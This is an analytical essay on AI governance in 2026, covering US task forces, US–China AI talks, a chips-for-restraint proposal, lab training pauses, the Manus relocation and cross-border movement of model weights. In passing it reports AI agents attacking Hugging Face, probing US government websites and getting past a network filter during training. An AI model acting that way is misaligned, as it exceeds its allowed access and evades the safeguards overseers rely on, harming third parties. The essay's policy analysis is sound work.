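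At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure protection, and law enforcement. A presidential science council led by Sacks will study the risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton has said that the government must be informed at each step but that "we're also not holding people back". Mandatory reporting would therefore let the government see more of what developers are doing without committing it to stop anything.

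A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, is even further from restraining developers, and its officials treat laboratories mainly as assets to defend. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its purpose as protecting American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

Congress may apply more pressure. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the technology companies. Some Democrats had already criticised the Force because Congress had not authorised it and it might not produce enforceable protections. Congressional investigators could demand records that the administration has not sought, but Trump could veto a law he thought too strict.

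### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

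The channel could be useful because a government that learns early about a runaway system can protect its own networks. But it connects governments, and the US government still has no general right to incident reports from its developers. The military commitment covers how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a laboratory from running a dangerous internal test.

Some analysts doubt that the meetings achieved much. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* quotes the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen, who thought China's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". The two countries still disagreed about chip controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data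 centres there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Chips in exchange for restraint

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the United States can't hold back China's AI industry indefinitely and also expect China to agree to a slower pace. Its example is a ban on recursive self-improvement, the closed loop of AI systems doing AI research. American chip controls limit China's supply of computing power, so Chinese laboratories need better algorithms to catch up, which AI could help them find. China would therefore do better to refuse the ban while the controls stay in place, because accepting it would mean giving up its best chance of overtaking a rival with far more chips.

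Suppose Beijing thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of matching American AI without a deal, and a 10 per cent chance if it accepts the ban while chip controls continue. Accepting would lower its chances by 20 percentage points. If the deal also gave China equal access to the world's chips, and this raised its chance to 50 per cent, accepting would leave it 20 points better off than having no deal. The institute therefore proposes that the United States offer to lift its controls in exchange for limits on both sides. It compares this with nuclear arms treaties that left the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal. It would keep the controls until such a deal is made, because Washington can trade them away only once.

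The argument assumes that China cares mainly about its position relative to the United States. If Chinese leaders fear that an American laboratory will lose control of a system, a ban on both countries also protects China, and Beijing might accept it even without full equality. The institute's reasoning is most persuasive if Chinese leaders consider such a disaster unlikely.

China may also not concede much for chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence. China is trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken the controls. Trump also reduced the controls' value in negotiations by suggesting that China might be able to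 buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway. But weak demand for the H200 doesn't show that China would turn down the best chips, which the institute would offer.

A reward of this kind could also reach Chinese developers more easily than a penalty would. Beijing already steers the industry partly by allocating computing power, and it could give imported chips only to laboratories that kept to the agreement. A developer that broke the agreement would then lose access to chips it needed, even if officials never fined it.

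China could also try offering Washington rewards. The United States wants it to buy more farm goods and ease its limits on exports of rare-earth minerals, which many industries need. China could ask for restraint on American AI laboratories as part of the exchange. But Washington has little reason to take on its own AI industry if it doubts that China will keep its promises, and by November China had made only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it had promised.

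### Training pauses and delayed releases

AI developers paused some of their most important work in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards models for success) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Both companies resumed most of this work after strengthening their safeguards. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

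No public account describes a government ordering any of these pauses. State attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress were demanding hearings, so the company had political reasons to be careful. It also had its own reasons, since its agents had attacked another company and it did not know how to prevent a repeat. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that developers will stop when they are frightened than that a government made them stop.

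Government pressure had a much clearer effect on releases. According to Leicht, officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily. Anthropic then lost the use of Fable 5 for weeks under the export order. Leicht thinks developers now cooperate, though no law requires it, because they fear harsher measures and share some of the government's worries. He argues that the government also depends on them for its lead over China and a rising stock market.

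Officials can influence a release more easily than an internal training run, because the developer has to announce a release and many customers are waiting for it. A foreign state that pressed Washington would therefore be more likely to change what developers sell than what they train.

Pressure can also make a company disclose less. A company that expects trouble can keep its summaries vague when it reports its risk assessments to California, as it must. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that technical staff, who know which assessments have taken place, could counter this by urging their employer to promise detailed reports in its published safety framework. The law would then make that promise binding. Skilled staff are hard to replace, so they have some influence over a company even where regulators have little. But an employee who depends on the company's success may keep quiet.

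### Manus in Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded by Chinese engineers, makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' models. In 2025 it raised $75 million from investors led by the American firm Benchmark, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal broke American limits on investment in Chinese AI. That summer Manus moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore and dismissed most of its other employees in China. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

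China still treated Manus as subject to its authority. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began investigating whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China's planning agency prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it. Such an order can return money and shares, but it can't remove any knowledge Meta's engineers had gained by then.

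A tanker owner could escape a flag state by registering with another, because the old registry controlled little except the paperwork. The Chinese government, by contrast, still had authority over the founders of Manus as Chinese citizens, and it could claim that the technology came from China. Its response should discourage other founders who want to leave. The case is weaker evidence about safety rules, since Manus apparently moved to reach American investors and customers rather than to avoid inspectors.

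Manus was also unusually easy to move, because it had no large data centres or frontier model of its own. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to replace buildings, power supplies and huge numbers of chips, and a new host country would make its own demands. Anthropic's planned 2.16-gigawatt data centre in Queensland, for example, needs approval from the state government and Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board. A developer that moved its headquarters could lose the exemption for American companies in the November chip rule. It might then need a licence from Washington to supply its new data centres in Singapore or Malaysia with chips.

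Staff can move abroad faster than facilities can, and the United States has fewer ways than China of stopping them. American courts normally can't prevent a researcher from taking a job abroad just because the government values the work. But the government can restrict what that person does there, as it did in 2022 when it barred Americans from helping China make advanced chips without a licence. Many of the researchers are foreigners who came to the United States to work at these laboratories, and not all of them would follow an employer to another country.

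Model weights can cross a border in minutes. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in about 13 minutes. The Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. The order against Anthropic suggests that officials could quickly impose a new restriction on a particular model. They would have to do so before the transfer, because nobody can reliably delete every copy afterwards.

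A developer that moved only its weights could keep selling its current model from abroad if it had enough chips there. To train a better one, it would need many more chips and most of its researchers, and Washington would still partly control its access to both.
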